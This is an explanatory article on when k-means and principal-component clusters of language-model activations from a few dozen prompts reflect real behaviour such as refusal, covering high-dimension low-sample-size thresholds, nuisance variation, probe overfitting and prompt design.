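# When clusters of model activations from a few prompts reflect real behaviour

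## Activation vectors, prompts and clusters

Clustering sorts items into groups by similarity, without labels that define the groups in advance. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained AI models, apply it to the numbers a language model computes while reading a prompt. They record the same few thousand numbers for each prompt in a set, and an algorithm groups prompts with similar numbers. If one group contains the requests the model refuses and the other contains the requests it carries out, that is some evidence that the model's internal state differs between the two kinds of request.

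Often there are only a few dozen prompts, so the number of prompts, n, is far smaller than d, the number of values recorded for each. Statisticians call this "high dimension, low sample size"; for language models, a plainer name is "the few-prompt regime". In this regime, a clustering algorithm set to return two groups will do so whatever the data, and the groups can look convincing on a plot even when the data has no real clusters.

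### From a prompt to a row of numbers

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are transformers, stacks of layers in which every layer updates a list of numbers for every token. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the update as

h(t, l) = h(t, l − 1) + Attn(t, l) + MLP(t, l)

Here h(t, l) is the list for token t after layer l. The attention term brings in information from that token and earlier ones, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on each token separately. Each layer only adds to a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. An activation vector is the list of d numbers read from one place in the model, such as the residual stream at one layer and one token. People loosely call its entries neuron values.

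Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers and a d of 4,096, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A 50-token prompt therefore produces 1,600 vectors, one for each token after each layer, and the researcher must pick one or combine several. Many pick the last token's vector, because attention has carried information from the whole prompt to that position. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, instead averages over the prompt's tokens, after dropping the start marker and tokens that hold only white space. Either way, n prompts become a table of n rows and d columns.

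Suppose a researcher runs 40 prompts through a model of this size, and the model refuses 20 and complies with 20. The table has 40 rows and 4,096 columns, for a total of 163,840 numbers. Each prompt also has a behaviour label, "refused" or "complied", which the researcher does not give to the clustering algorithm.

### Four prompts and three neurons

A much smaller table shows what the algorithms do. It holds four prompts and three neurons, and each column already has its mean subtracted.

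| Prompt | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| C | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| D | −2 | 0 | −1 |

The most familiar clustering algorithm is k-means. The user chooses the number of groups, k, and the algorithm looks for the grouping with the smallest total squared distance between each row and the mean of its group. Four prompts can form two groups in seven ways. Grouping A with B and C with D gives a total of 4, while the next best groupings separate one prompt from the other three and give totals of about 13.3. Forty prompts can form two groups in about 550 billion ways, so in practice k-means starts from a guess and improves it step by step.

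Principal component analysis finds the axis along which the rows spread out most, then the axis at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. Each axis is a principal component direction, and a prompt's coordinate along it is a principal component score. *Validation in Principal Components Analysis Applied to EEG Data* describes the new variables as linear combinations of the old ones, in decreasing order of variation. In a real model a direction mixes thousands of neurons, but in the toy table the first direction is just neuron 1. The scores along it are 2, 2, −2 and −2, and it accounts for 16 of the 20 units of squared spread.

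Both methods can run on a second, smaller table that holds the inner product of every pair of prompts, called the inner-product table or Gram matrix. The inner product of two prompts is found by multiplying their values neuron by neuron and adding the results. For A and B, it is 2 × 2 + 1 × (−1) + 0 × 0 = 3.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | −4 | −4 |
| B | 3 | 5 | −4 | −4 |
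| C | −4 | −4 | 5 | 3 |
| D | −4 | −4 | 3 | 5 |

The squared distance between two prompts is the sum of their diagonal entries minus twice their inner product. For A and B that is 5 + 5 − 6 = 4, and for A and C it is 5 + 5 + 8 = 18. Calculating the squared distances directly from the neuron values gives the same answers.

K-means also needs the squared distance from a prompt to a group's mean, and the mean is not one of the rows. *Adaptive Evolutionary Clustering* (2011) gives a formula for this distance that uses only inner products between prompts. It takes the prompt's inner product with itself, subtracts twice the prompt's average inner product with the group's members, and adds the average of all inner products within the group. The squared distance from A to the mean of C and D is 5 + 8 + 4 = 17, and from A to the mean of A and B it is 5 − 8 + 4 = 1. K-means therefore doesn't need the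 neuron values once the small table exists. *Scalable Second-order Riemannian Optimization for K-means Clustering* (2025) likewise notes that the k-means objective involves the data only through their Gram matrix.

The small n by n table also gives the principal component scores. These are usually computed from the covariance matrix, a d by d table of how the neurons vary together. On the same scale, the two tables share their nonzero eigenvalues, the numbers that measure spread along each direction, a fact Jung and Marron (2009) use in *PCA Consistency in High Dimension, Low Sample Size Context*. For the toy data these eigenvalues are 16, 2 and 2. *Principal component analysis revisited* points out that the n by n table is the practical one to use when there are no more rows than columns. For the 40 prompts it has 820 distinct entries, while the covariance matrix has more than eight million.

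This holds for straight-line distance and for cosine similarity, which is an inner product divided by the lengths of the two vectors. It fails for a distance that adds up absolute differences neuron by neuron. K-means is tied to squared straight-line distance anyway. *Clustering* (2022) explains that with absolute differences, the best centre of a group is its median instead of its mean.

The clusters don't identify particular neurons, because rotating all the vectors together changes every neuron value but doesn't change the inner-product table. With so few prompts, that table gives the algorithm only 820 numbers, so the 4,096 columns don't amount to 4,096 independent pieces of evidence about the grouping. Each of the 820 numbers is a sum over all the columns, including those unrelated to refusing.

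### Noise, nuisance and behaviour

A plot of the 40 prompts by their first two principal component scores, coloured by k-means cluster, could show one colour on the left and the other on the right for at least three quite different reasons.

The clusters may reflect noise, meaning variation between prompts of the same group that has no group structure. K-means with k set to 2 will cut even a structureless cloud of points in half, usually across its longest axis, which is also the direction of the first principal component. That axis may be meaningless, since Jung and Marron prove that when the variance is spread thinly enough over many dimensions, and the number of dimensions grows while the number of samples stays fixed, the sample's directions tend towards "an arbitrary choice". A researcher can check for this by running the same procedure on a null model, which describes data without groups,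 and seeing how strong a clustering it produces.

Real groups can still show up when there are few rows. Jung and Marron also plot 56 patients by the activity of 2,530 genes, and the first three principal components separate four known types of lung tissue. The types differed enough to shape those components. The gap needed to separate two groups depends on the noise and on n.

Topic, length and template all leave structure in the activations, so the groups may be real but reflect one of these instead of the behaviour of interest. Such unwanted structure is called nuisance variation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) created an example deliberately in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, and both k-means and principal component analysis of its activations separated positive from negative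 reviews well. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, both methods sorted by the added word instead, and their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance. Sentiment was still visible as a weaker grouping when the activations were plotted. A comparison with noise would not have exposed the problem, because the added words did change the activations.

This can also happen without a planted word. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 750 questions, split equally between benchmarks of deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning, and recorded 5,120 activation values per question. UMAP, a nonlinear method for drawing data in two dimensions, produced three clean clusters. A linear probe, which is a classifier with flat boundaries fitted to labels, distinguished the three types with 100%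 accuracy. But each type came from its own dataset, with its own format. After the researchers removed the part of the activations they could predict from the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response, accuracy dropped to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

They conclude that format explains the whole separation, which is more than their design can support. Dataset and reasoning type coincide exactly in these 750 questions, so removing the effect of dataset would also have removed any real difference in reasoning. The experiment shows only that these data cannot distinguish the two explanations. Distinguishing them requires prompts in which the nuisance variable, here format, varies independently of the behaviour.

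The wording of prompts can greatly change an activation vector. Noël studied the direction in activation space from prompts framed as ordinary use to prompts framed as a test of the model, with the same task text in both. Directions built from different tasks with the same framing were almost parallel, with a cosine of 0.9995. With different framings, the cosine fell to 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

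Finally, the groups may match the behaviour. To check this, researchers can compare the groups with the withheld labels, for instance using the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. Even when agreement is high, nuisance variation could still explain the groups if, say, all the refused prompts are also the short ones.

Activation vectors can group by the model's behaviour or by a property of the prompt, depending on the token at which the researcher reads them. Zhao and colleagues tested three chat models on harmful and harmless requests, reading the vector at the last token of each request and again at the last token of the chat template that follows it. Harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused show which grouping is stronger at each position. At the end of the request, the vectors for these cases mostly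 lay nearer to those for other requests of the same harmfulness. At the end of the template, they lay nearer to those for requests that got the same response, though in Llama 2 this was true only in the later layers. The researchers used labels to compute the group centres, so it is unclear whether a clustering algorithm without labels would have found either grouping.

### Why a dividing boundary proves little

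With only a few prompts, a flat boundary can almost always separate the activations labelled as refusals from the rest, so finding one is weak evidence that the clusters reflect real behaviour.

In the toy table, grouping A with C and B with D ignores the obvious structure. Yet neuron 2 plus neuron 3 equals 1 for A and C and −1 for B and D, so a boundary at zero separates the two groups perfectly. In general, a boundary consists of d weights and one constant. Requiring it to give +1 for every point in one group and −1 for every point in the other sets n equations in d + 1 unknowns, where n is the number of points. When d is at least n − 1 and the points are in general position (no point lies in the flat space through the others), a solution exists for every possible labelling. The 40 prompts give 40 equations in 4,097 unknowns, so a boundary exists for each of the 550 billion ways to split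 them into two groups.

*Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) describes an effect called complete data piling, following a 2010 result by Ahn and Marron. When the data are projected onto a certain direction, every member of one class lands on a single point and every member of the other class lands on another. If the labels were shuffled, a plot along the corresponding direction would also show two perfect spikes.

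A boundary therefore has to be tested on prompts that were not used to fit it, and shuffled labels make a useful control. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), probes for a concept of time reached 99.2% accuracy at the best of 36 layers, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near 50% at every layer. If the probes had been trained on only 40 prompts and scored on those same prompts, both figures would have been 100%.

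Clustering avoids this problem because it doesn't use the labels to form groups. But it can miss a distinction that the model represents in a direction that contributes little to the distances between prompts, so a plot without clusters doesn't show that the distinction is missing. On the same data where the probe reached 99.2%, the first two principal components showed no separation, and the first accounted for only 2–5% of the variance.

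### What changes with millions of vectors

Most of these worries about n and d matter less when clustering uses much more data. In one recursive k-means study, the experimenter ran 50,000 documents, truncated to 512 tokens, through Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and kept a residual-stream vector for nearly every token at layer 20, almost 25 million in all. K-means on a random million of these vectors produced 64 clusters, which were split in two repeatedly until there were 2,048. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists the model's d as 3,584, so there were about 7,000 vectors for every value in a vector. Tokens from the same document are not independent, but even the documents outnumber the values by about 14 to 1. In the 40-prompt example, there are about 100 values for every prompt.

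The experimenter used a decoy test to check whether the clusters were meaningful. A second language model received two sets of 20 text snippets, one from a single cluster and the other with one snippet from each of 20 other clusters, and had to identify the set from the single cluster. It succeeded about 97% of the time, compared with about 79% for features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many rarely active parts. The comparison favours the clusters, because at the 64-cluster level the 20 snippets were the most typical of about 161,000 candidates per cluster, whereas an autoencoder feature had only about 39 candidates.

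Such a test cannot be run on forty prompts in two groups, because there are not 20 other clusters to supply decoys and the 20 "best" examples of a group would be the whole group. The test also checks only whether the members of a cluster share a theme that a reader can recognise. Many of the Qwen clusters had one, such as verbs, place names or the word "in" at the start of a sentence, and a cluster of film reviews that all end in "Banana" would pass just as easily.

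## How far apart two groups must be

Suppose that within each group of 20 prompts, each of the 4,096 neuron values varies independently around the group's mean, with normally distributed noise of variance 1 ("unit noise"). The groups then differ only in their means, and an algorithm without labels can find them only if the gap between those means is large enough. Statisticians usually calculate the required gap by letting the number of prompts n, the number of neuron values d, or both grow without bound, because this simplifies the formulas. The gap they calculate for 40 prompts depends on which of these grows.

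### Three limits

Jung and Marron describe three limits for the sample size n and the dimension d. In the classical limit, n grows so much faster than d that d/n shrinks to zero. In random matrix theory, n and d grow together and d/n approaches a constant. In the "high dimension, low sample size" limit, n stays fixed and only d grows. They find all three informative, and compare choosing among them to choosing between the normal and Poisson approximations to a binomial distribution, where the better one depends on the data.

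The classical limit applies when there are so many prompts that averaging removes almost all the noise from the two group means. The only remaining errors then come from prompts whose own noise puts them on the wrong side, and d no longer matters. Forty prompts are far too few for this. The average of 20 vectors with unit noise typically misses the true mean by √(4,096/20), or about 14, and the difference between two such averages is off by about 20. If the true gap were 6, even a researcher who had all the labels would estimate its direction poorly.

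Keeping the number of prompts n at 40 while the number of neurons d grows shows clearly how the points are arranged, but it can't show how much adding prompts would help. We can study that by letting n and d grow together, with d/n fixed at 4,096/40 = 102.4.

*Fundamental Limits of Low-Rank Matrix Estimation with Diverging Aspect Ratios* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) shows that the threshold for two equal groups is the same whether d/n stays constant or grows without bound as n grows. This matters because a single dataset doesn't determine how d grows with n. For example, 100 samples in 1,000 dimensions could belong to a series with d = 10n or to one with d = n^1.5. If the two series led to different predictions, we wouldn't know which to use for the 40 prompts. But 40 is a small number, so a change that is abrupt in the limit will be gradual in practice, and the thresholds below are rough guides.

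### Noise puts all the prompts at about the same distance

At each neuron, the values for two prompts from the same group differ by an amount with mean 0 and variance 2, so the squared difference has mean 2 and variance 8. Summed over 4,096 neurons, the squared distance averages 8,192, with a standard deviation of √(8 × 4,096), or about 181. Nearly every pair is therefore within a few per cent of the same distance.

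A similar calculation gives the noise in one prompt a squared length of about 4,096, and the noise in two prompts an inner product of 0, give or take 64. Because 64 is so small compared with 4,096, the two noise vectors are almost at right angles. The points lie near the corners of a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three points and a regular tetrahedron for four. Jung and Marron credit this geometric description to Hall, Marron and Neeman.

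A gap between the groups raises the average squared distance between prompts in different groups by the square of the gap. A gap of 6.4 raises it from 8,192 to about 8,232, an increase of less than a quarter of the standard deviation of these squared distances. One distance is therefore not enough to tell whether two prompts belong to the same group. But 40 prompts form 780 pairs, 400 of them across the groups, and a method that pools all the pairs can detect the shift.

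Neurons in a real model do not vary independently. Write Σ for the covariance matrix of the noise within a group, λ₁, λ₂ and so on for the noise variances along its principal axes, and tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Then tr(Σ) is the total noise variance and tr(Σ²) is the sum of the squared λs. The effective dimension is

effective dimension = tr(Σ)² / tr(Σ²) = (λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²)

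The effective dimension equals d when all the variances are equal and 1 when a single axis holds all the noise. If one axis holds even a tenth of the noise, the effective dimension is below 100. For normal noise, the standard deviation of the squared distances within a group is √(2 / effective dimension) times their average. That is about 2% of the average when the effective dimension is 4,096 and 20% when it is 50.

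The sphericity condition requires the effective dimension to grow without bound as d grows. Jung and Marron prove that the points then become equidistant in the limit, provided the coordinates along the principal axes don't depend on each other too strongly. The sphericity condition holds if the variances, in order of size, fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, or more slowly. It fails if they fall exponentially, or if the largest one grows in proportion to d. Even when the condition holds, the effective dimension can grow slowly. In 4,096 dimensions, variances of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on give an effective dimension of only 48.

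Distances can also be unequal when every coordinate has the same variance. Jung and Marron take an example from John Kent in which each point is randomly quiet or loud, and loud points have more noise in every coordinate. If quiet prompts have noise variance 1 and loud ones 1.1, squared distances average 8,192 between two quiet prompts, 9,011 between two loud ones and 8,602 between one of each. The two kinds have the same mean, but an algorithm could still pick up the structure in these distances. Activation vectors might behave like this if some prompts produce larger values than others.

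### When the first component splits the groups

With n fixed and d growing, Yata and Aoshima (2015), in *Principal component analysis based clustering for high-dimension, low-sample-size data*, prove that the first principal component separates two groups if the squared gap outweighs several kinds of noise. Writing gap² for the squared gap and Σ₁ and Σ₂ for the two groups' noise, the conditions are:

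- √tr(Σᵢ²) / gap² → 0 for each group. The largest variance along any axis must then also be small next to gap², since it can't exceed √tr(Σᵢ²).
- The squared distance from a prompt to its own group's mean varies little compared with gap². Normal noise has this property whenever √tr(Σᵢ²) is small next to gap².
- (tr(Σ₁) − tr(Σ₂)) / gap² → 0, so the groups have nearly the same total variance.

When the two groups are far enough apart, the principal component scores approach two values, one for each group. If the scores are scaled so that their squares average 1, these values are √(n₂/n₁) for the n₁ prompts in one group and −√(n₁/n₂) for the n₂ prompts in the other. For 20 refusals and 20 compliant answers, the values are 1 and −1, so the sign of a score is enough to tell which group its prompt belongs to.

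In the running example, √tr(Σ²) is √4,096 = 64, so gap² has to be well above 64. If gap² is 640, which means a gap of about 25, distances across the groups are 3.5 standard deviations longer than distances within them. The condition on total variance is easier to overlook. Each group's total is 4,096, so if the refused prompts had 15% more noise variance than the others, the totals would differ by about 614, almost as much as the gap² of 640.

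Extra neurons do harm when they add noise but no difference between the groups; a large d is not harmful in itself. In one of the paper's simulated examples, every dimension has the same difference between the groups, so gap² grows in proportion to d while √tr(Σ²) grows more slowly. With only three samples, the estimated scores moved closer to the predicted ones as d increased from 5 to 5,000.

Yata and Aoshima then tried real data from 128 tumour samples, 95 of a B-cell type and 33 of a T-cell type, with the activity of 12,625 genes measured in each. With the first five samples of each type, the scores gathered near the two predicted values. With 20 of each, the same split as in the 40-prompt example, the sign of the first component sorted 38 of the 40 correctly, and the other two looked like outliers. With all 128 samples, a plot still seemed to show two clusters, but the sign of the first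 component no longer separated them.

Having more data made the result worse because it also made the groups unequal. The gap between the groups adds p₁p₂ × gap² to the variance of the whole dataset, where p₁ and p₂ are the groups' shares, and p₁p₂ is largest when the groups are equal. The larger group's own noise also counts for more, and the B-cell samples' largest noise variance was an estimated 1.6 times that of the T-cell samples. The researchers removed the two outliers and tried other mixtures. Sixteen B-cell samples with 31 T-cell samples worked, as did 31 of each, but 62 B-cell samples with 31 T-cell samples failed, so the result depends on which group is larger as well as on the balance between them.

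A leukaemia dataset with 12,582 genes, 24 samples of one type and 20 of another, violated the conditions more clearly. The largest noise variances in the two groups were an estimated 0.47 × gap² and 0.79 × gap², when they should have been close to zero. In the pooled data, the second group's noisiest axis contributed a variance of about 0.36 × gap², and the gap contributed only 0.25 × gap². The first component therefore reflected noise, and the second separated the types perfectly. Yata and Aoshima could see this because they had the labels, but someone without labels who looked only at the first component would have missed the separation.

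### The threshold for principal components

Two groups separate almost perfectly when the ratio of noise to gap² is small, but they begin to show at much larger ratios. We can find where by subtracting the midpoint of the two means from every prompt's activations and computing the inner products between prompts. With unit noise, the inner product of two different prompts averages gap²/4 if they belong to the same group and −gap²/4 if they don't, and it varies around these averages by about √d.

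The pattern of pluses and minuses is the same in every row, up to a sign, so it adds up across the table. Its eigenvalue, which measures its strength, is n × gap²/4. The noise has no such pattern, and its strength grows only with √n × √d. Random matrix theory shows that the first principal component starts to pick up the pattern when n × gap²/4 exceeds √(nd), or

gap² > 4 × √(d/n)

For 40 prompts in 4,096 dimensions, the right-hand side is 4 × √102.4, about 40.5, so the gap must exceed 6.4 noise standard deviations. *Phase transitions and optimal algorithms in high-dimensional Gaussian mixture clustering* (Lesieur, De Bacco and colleagues, 2016) obtains the same threshold with methods from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous. Montanari and Wu prove the stronger result that, below this threshold, no method does better than guessing in the limit, even when given the noise level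 and the size of the gap.

A gap of 6.4 spread evenly over 4,096 neurons is a difference of only 0.1 standard deviations per neuron. If only a few neurons differ, methods that look for sparse differences may do better, and Montanari and Wu warn that their result doesn't cover such cases.

Above the threshold, they give a formula for the best accuracy any method can reach. Solving it numerically for the example gives the following.

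| Squared gap | Gap | Best share of prompts sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6.4 | 50% (guessing) |
| 51 | 7.1 | 79% |
| 61 | 7.8 | 89% |
| 81 | 9.0 | 97% |

With this gap, an unsupervised method sorts prompts no better than chance, but a researcher who knew the direction of the gap could ignore the noise in all other directions. Along that direction, the groups would form two bell curves with centres 6.4 standard deviations apart, and a cut halfway between them would put 99.9% of prompts on the correct side.

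Labels give only limited help, because they don't reveal the exact direction that separates the groups. Suppose a researcher knows the labels of 39 prompts and assigns the last one by comparing it with the two group averages. Ndaoud (2018) analyses this rule in *Sharp Optimal Recovery in the Two Component Gaussian Mixture Model*. His formula gives an accuracy of roughly 83% at a gap of 6.4 and about 97% at a gap of 9. At the larger gap, the accuracy is much the same as the best possible without any labels. Ndaoud concludes that when groups are far enough apart, placing a new point is almost as hard with all the earlier labels as with none.

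With ten times as many prompts (n = 400), the threshold for the squared gap would fall by a factor of √10 to 12.8, which is a gap of about 3.6. At that gap, knowing the direction would give an accuracy of 96%, or about 15 errors in 400 prompts. Unequal groups raise the threshold because the same gap then adds less variance. If the model refused only 5 of the 40 prompts, the threshold for the first component would be a squared gap of about 93.

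Montanari and Wu tested the limit at small n by simulating 100 points in 2,000 dimensions and running four standard methods, including k-means and hierarchical clustering, 100 times at each setting. Accuracy began to rise above chance near the predicted limit. They also drew 30 people from each of two populations in the 1000 Genomes Project, with 100,000 genetic variants per person, and added noise to make the task harder. Over 1,000 repetitions, k-means told the populations apart better than chance.

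For five of the ten pairs of populations, k-means sorted people better than chance in each of two separate sets of 60, but the cluster centres from the two sets were not significantly correlated. This matches the theory, in which a method can recover part of the grouping from a table with far more columns than rows while learning essentially nothing about the direction of the gap between the groups. A useful split of 40 prompts therefore may not give a direction that works on other prompts.

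### The same noise in fewer directions

If the total noise variance stays at 4,096 but the effective dimension is 50, tr(Σ²) is 4,096²/50, and its square root rises from 64 to about 579. Average distances stay the same, but the standard deviation of the squared distances grows from 181 to about 1,638. Under Yata and Aoshima's conditions, the squared gap must now be well above 579.

Correlated noise makes clustering harder because it makes unrelated prompts look alike. When the noise is spread over 4,096 directions, two prompts rarely share much of it, and their inner product typically differs from zero by about 64. When the same amount of noise is confined to 50 directions, two prompts often have similar noise by chance, and the typical difference rises to 579. An algorithm without labels can easily mistake these chance similarities for a group.

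The simplest case has 50 directions with a variance of about 82 each and no noise elsewhere. If the gap lies within those directions, this is a 50-dimensional problem with more noise per direction. The threshold for the squared gap rises from 40 to 4 × 82 × √(50/40), or about 366, so the gap itself has to be about 19.

A low effective dimension doesn't by itself mean the groups must be far apart. If the noise were confined to 50 directions, with a variance of only 1 in each, a squared gap of 4.5 would be enough.

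Giraud and Verzelen (2018), in *Partial recovery bounds for clustering with the relaxed K-means*, study noise of any shape. Their method replaces the search over groupings in k-means with an easier optimisation problem. For two equal groups with the same covariance, it sorts better than chance if gap² exceeds a constant times the larger of

λ₁ and √(tr(Σ²)/n)

The constant is unspecified, so the result shows how the difficulty grows but doesn't give an exact threshold. With unit noise the two quantities are 1 and 10, and with 50 equal axes they are 82 and 92. With variances that fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, scaled to the same total of 4,096, they are about 460 and 93. The effective dimension is about 50 in both correlated cases, but in the last one the single axis with the largest variance sets the requirement.

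Adding prompts reduces √(tr(Σ²)/n) but not λ₁. If one axis of noise dominates, it may help more to find out what varies along it, such as prompt length, than to add prompts of the same kind.

(Giraud and Verzelen also use the term "effective rank", but for a different quantity, tr(Σ²)/λ₁². It is below 2 for the falling variances, whose effective dimension is 48.)

Someone who knew Σ could rescale the data to make the noise equal in all directions, as Montanari and Wu assume. This rescaling is not realistic here, because 40 prompts are far too few to estimate Σ.

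### Some prompts, most prompts or all of them

"Finding the groups" can mean several things, and they need different gaps. *Information-theoretic bounds and phase transitions in clustering, sparse PCA, and submatrix localization* (Banks, Moore and colleagues, 2017) separates detection, which is telling reliably whether the data contain groups or only noise, from reconstruction, which is recovering the underlying structure better than chance. For two equal groups, however, both become possible at the same threshold, 4 × √(d/n).

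Sorting nearly every prompt correctly takes more, and sorting all of them takes more again. Ndaoud finds a sharp threshold for getting every single point right. With unit noise and natural logarithms, it is

gap² = 4 × log n × (1 + √(1 + 2d / (n log n)))

| Smallest squared gap (gap in brackets) | 40 prompts | 400 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Groups begin to show | 40 (6.4) | 12.8 (3.6) |
| Every prompt sorted correctly | 126 (11.2) | 74 (8.6) |
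| Every prompt sorted correctly, direction known | 30 (5.4) | 48 (6.9) |

The bottom row rises with n because there are more prompts to sort correctly. With 40 prompts, a gap of 6 would be enough to sort every prompt if the direction were known, but too small for the groups to show at all if the direction were unknown. With 400 prompts, any gap large enough to sort every prompt along a known direction is also large enough for the groups to show when the direction is unknown.

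Ndaoud puts the boundary between the two situations at about d = n log n. Below it, not knowing the direction makes almost no difference when the aim is to sort every point. The boundary is at about 150 dimensions for 40 prompts and about 2,400 for 400. A model with 4,096 values per vector is above both, so both sets are on the difficult side. Getting below the boundary in that model would take around 600 prompts.

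Between the extremes, the share of misplaced prompts falls quickly as the gap grows. Giraud and Verzelen show that, for their version of k-means, it falls at least exponentially in a signal-to-noise ratio. When d is much larger than n and the gap is moderate, this ratio is proportional to n × gap⁴ / tr(Σ²), so doubling the gap raises it as much as using 16 times as many prompts.

With a few dozen prompts, sorting most of them correctly is usually a sensible aim. If two prompts out of 40 were misplaced, the clusters would still clearly match the refusals, and the squared gap would need to be only about 75, instead of the 126 needed to sort all 40 correctly.

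### When finding the groups takes too much computation

Two equal groups with noise that is the same in all directions can be found without trying every possible grouping. In other settings, that search may be the only way to find a grouping, which puts it out of reach even though it is present in the data. For the two-group case, Ndaoud gives a fast procedure that reaches the threshold for perfect sorting. It deletes the diagonal of the inner-product table, takes the signs of the leading eigenvector as a first guess, and then repeatedly reassigns each point to the side with which its inner products agree. Principal components can detect the groups as soon as detection becomes possible.

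Lesieur and colleagues predict that the two limits separate when the number of groups exceeds 4 + 2√(n/d). That is about 4.2 for the 40 prompts, so the separation begins at five groups. They call the range between the two limits the hard phase. In this range, the data contain enough information for better-than-chance sorting, but their fast algorithm, started without a hint, does no better than chance.

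The hard phase is narrow when there are few groups. According to a table of exact limits by Montanari and Wu, the squared gap at which five groups become recoverable in principle is only 1% below the one that fast methods need. For eight groups, it is 8% below. In the 40-prompt example with eight groups of five, the squared gap must be about 149 for recovery in principle and 162 for recovery by fast methods. Two groups need only 40, so for small sets of prompts, the number of groups raises the required gap much more than the limits of fast methods do.

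When the number of groups, K, is large, fast methods do seem to need a much larger gap than is enough in principle. *Computation-information gap in high-dimensional clustering* (Even, Giraud and Verzelen, 2024) considers data with d at least as large as n. Ignoring constants and terms that grow slowly with n, a squared gap of √(dK log K / n) is enough in principle when d is much larger than n, while fast methods seem to need the smaller of √(dK²/n) and √d. The √d comes from hierarchical clustering, which compares prompts pair by pair, so the gap it needs doesn't depend on n.

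Nobody has proved that a fast algorithm can't do better, but Even and colleagues show that no low-degree polynomial of the data can. Since these polynomials can imitate most of the fast methods now in use, many researchers accept this as good evidence that other fast algorithms can't do better either. Exhaustive search is impractical even for a small set, since there are about 3 × 10³¹ ways to sort 40 prompts into eight groups.

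## Choosing prompts and preparing activations

The thresholds in the previous section assume that the 40 prompts are independent and that only refusal separates them. Whether this is true depends on how the researcher writes the prompts. Reading a different layer or rescaling the neuron values can also create or erase clusters.

### Counting independent prompts

A researcher who needs 40 prompts might write eight requests and word each one five ways. The table then has 40 rows, but the five versions of a request share its topic, most of its words and usually the model's response. If the five versions gave identical vectors, the threshold would depend on eight prompts instead of 40. The squared gap at which two groups begin to show would then rise from about 40 to about 90, which is 4 × √(4,096/8).

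Real rewordings differ from one another. Suppose half of each prompt's noise comes from the request, so that all five versions share it. The squared distance between two versions then averages 4,096, compared with 8,192 for prompts from different requests. That difference of 4,096 is much larger than a squared gap of 81, which is enough to sort 97% of 40 independent prompts correctly, so a clustering algorithm will tend to keep the versions of a request together.

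This makes it easier for a meaningless split to match the labels. Eight requests can be split into two groups in only 127 ways, while 40 separate prompts can be split in about 550 billion. If the model treats all versions of a request alike, and the algorithm picks one of the 127 splits at random, the clusters will match the refusals perfectly about once in 127 attempts.

Sampling several completions of one prompt gives no new vectors at the prompt's last token, because a token's vector depends only on that token and earlier ones. If the model refuses in six of ten completions, the ten identical vectors will have different labels, and no clustering can separate the refusals from the other completions. It is better to keep one vector and record a refusal rate of 60%.

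Templates also reduce variety. If all 40 prompts fill the slots of one template, the clusters may hold only for that template. If the prompts use four templates, the activations can cluster by template.

Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, accounted for shared origins among 85 prompts about contradictions and paradoxes. The prompts came from 17 cases, such as "This sentence is false", each with three rewordings and a similar but coherent statement. Lee recorded 2,560 values per prompt from Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, and trained probes to tell coherent statements from the rest. Lee kept all five prompts from a case together in either the training data or the test data, and shuffled labels only within a case to estimate chance performance. Lee still warns that confidence intervals calculated over the 85 prompts overstate the prompts' independence.

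For clustering, the simplest remedy is to keep one version of each request or to average the versions into one vector, which also removes some noise. In the example where versions share half their noise, averaging five versions of each of eight requests would give a threshold of about 54. The threshold would be 90 with one version of each request and 40 with 40 independent prompts.

### Varying topic and format separately from behaviour

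Independent prompts can still fall into groups that have nothing to do with refusing. A crossed design guards against this by using every combination of behaviour and nuisance variable equally often. Suppose half the 40 prompts are about chemistry and half about computer security, and the model refuses ten of each. Let the squared gap between topics be 400 and the squared gap between behaviours 100, with the two differences at right angles in activation space. The group means then lie at these positions:

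| Ten prompts in each group | Topic axis | Behaviour axis | Topic axis after subtracting topic means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, refused | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Chemistry, complied | 10 | −5 | 0 |
| Security, refused | −10 | 5 | 0 |
| Security, complied | −10 | −5 | 0 |

Suppose 40 prompts divide evenly by topic and also by behaviour, and the mean activations are 20 units apart for the two topics and 10 for the two behaviours. An even split adds a quarter of the squared distance between the group means to the variance, so topic contributes 100 and behaviour 25. Over the 40 prompts, splitting by topic reduces the total squared distance that k-means minimises by about 4,000, while splitting by behaviour reduces it by about 1,000. K-means with two clusters will therefore split the prompts by topic, and so will the first principal component.

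The researcher chose the topics, so they can subtract each topic's mean vector without looking at the behaviour labels. This gives both topics the same mean and leaves positions on the behaviour axis unchanged, so behaviour is now the largest difference. Its squared gap of 100 is well above the threshold of 40, so clustering should find it.

Subtracting topic means works less well when topic and behaviour are correlated. If 15 of the 20 refused prompts were about chemistry and 15 of the 20 others were about security, the topic means would include part of the behaviour difference, and subtracting them would reduce the variance due to behaviour from 25 to 18.75. Without the subtraction, a researcher would get topic clusters that match the behaviour for 30 of the 40 prompts, and could mistake this for partial success. If all the refused prompts were about chemistry and all the others about security,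 subtraction would remove the whole behaviour difference, as in the study where each type of reasoning came from its own dataset.

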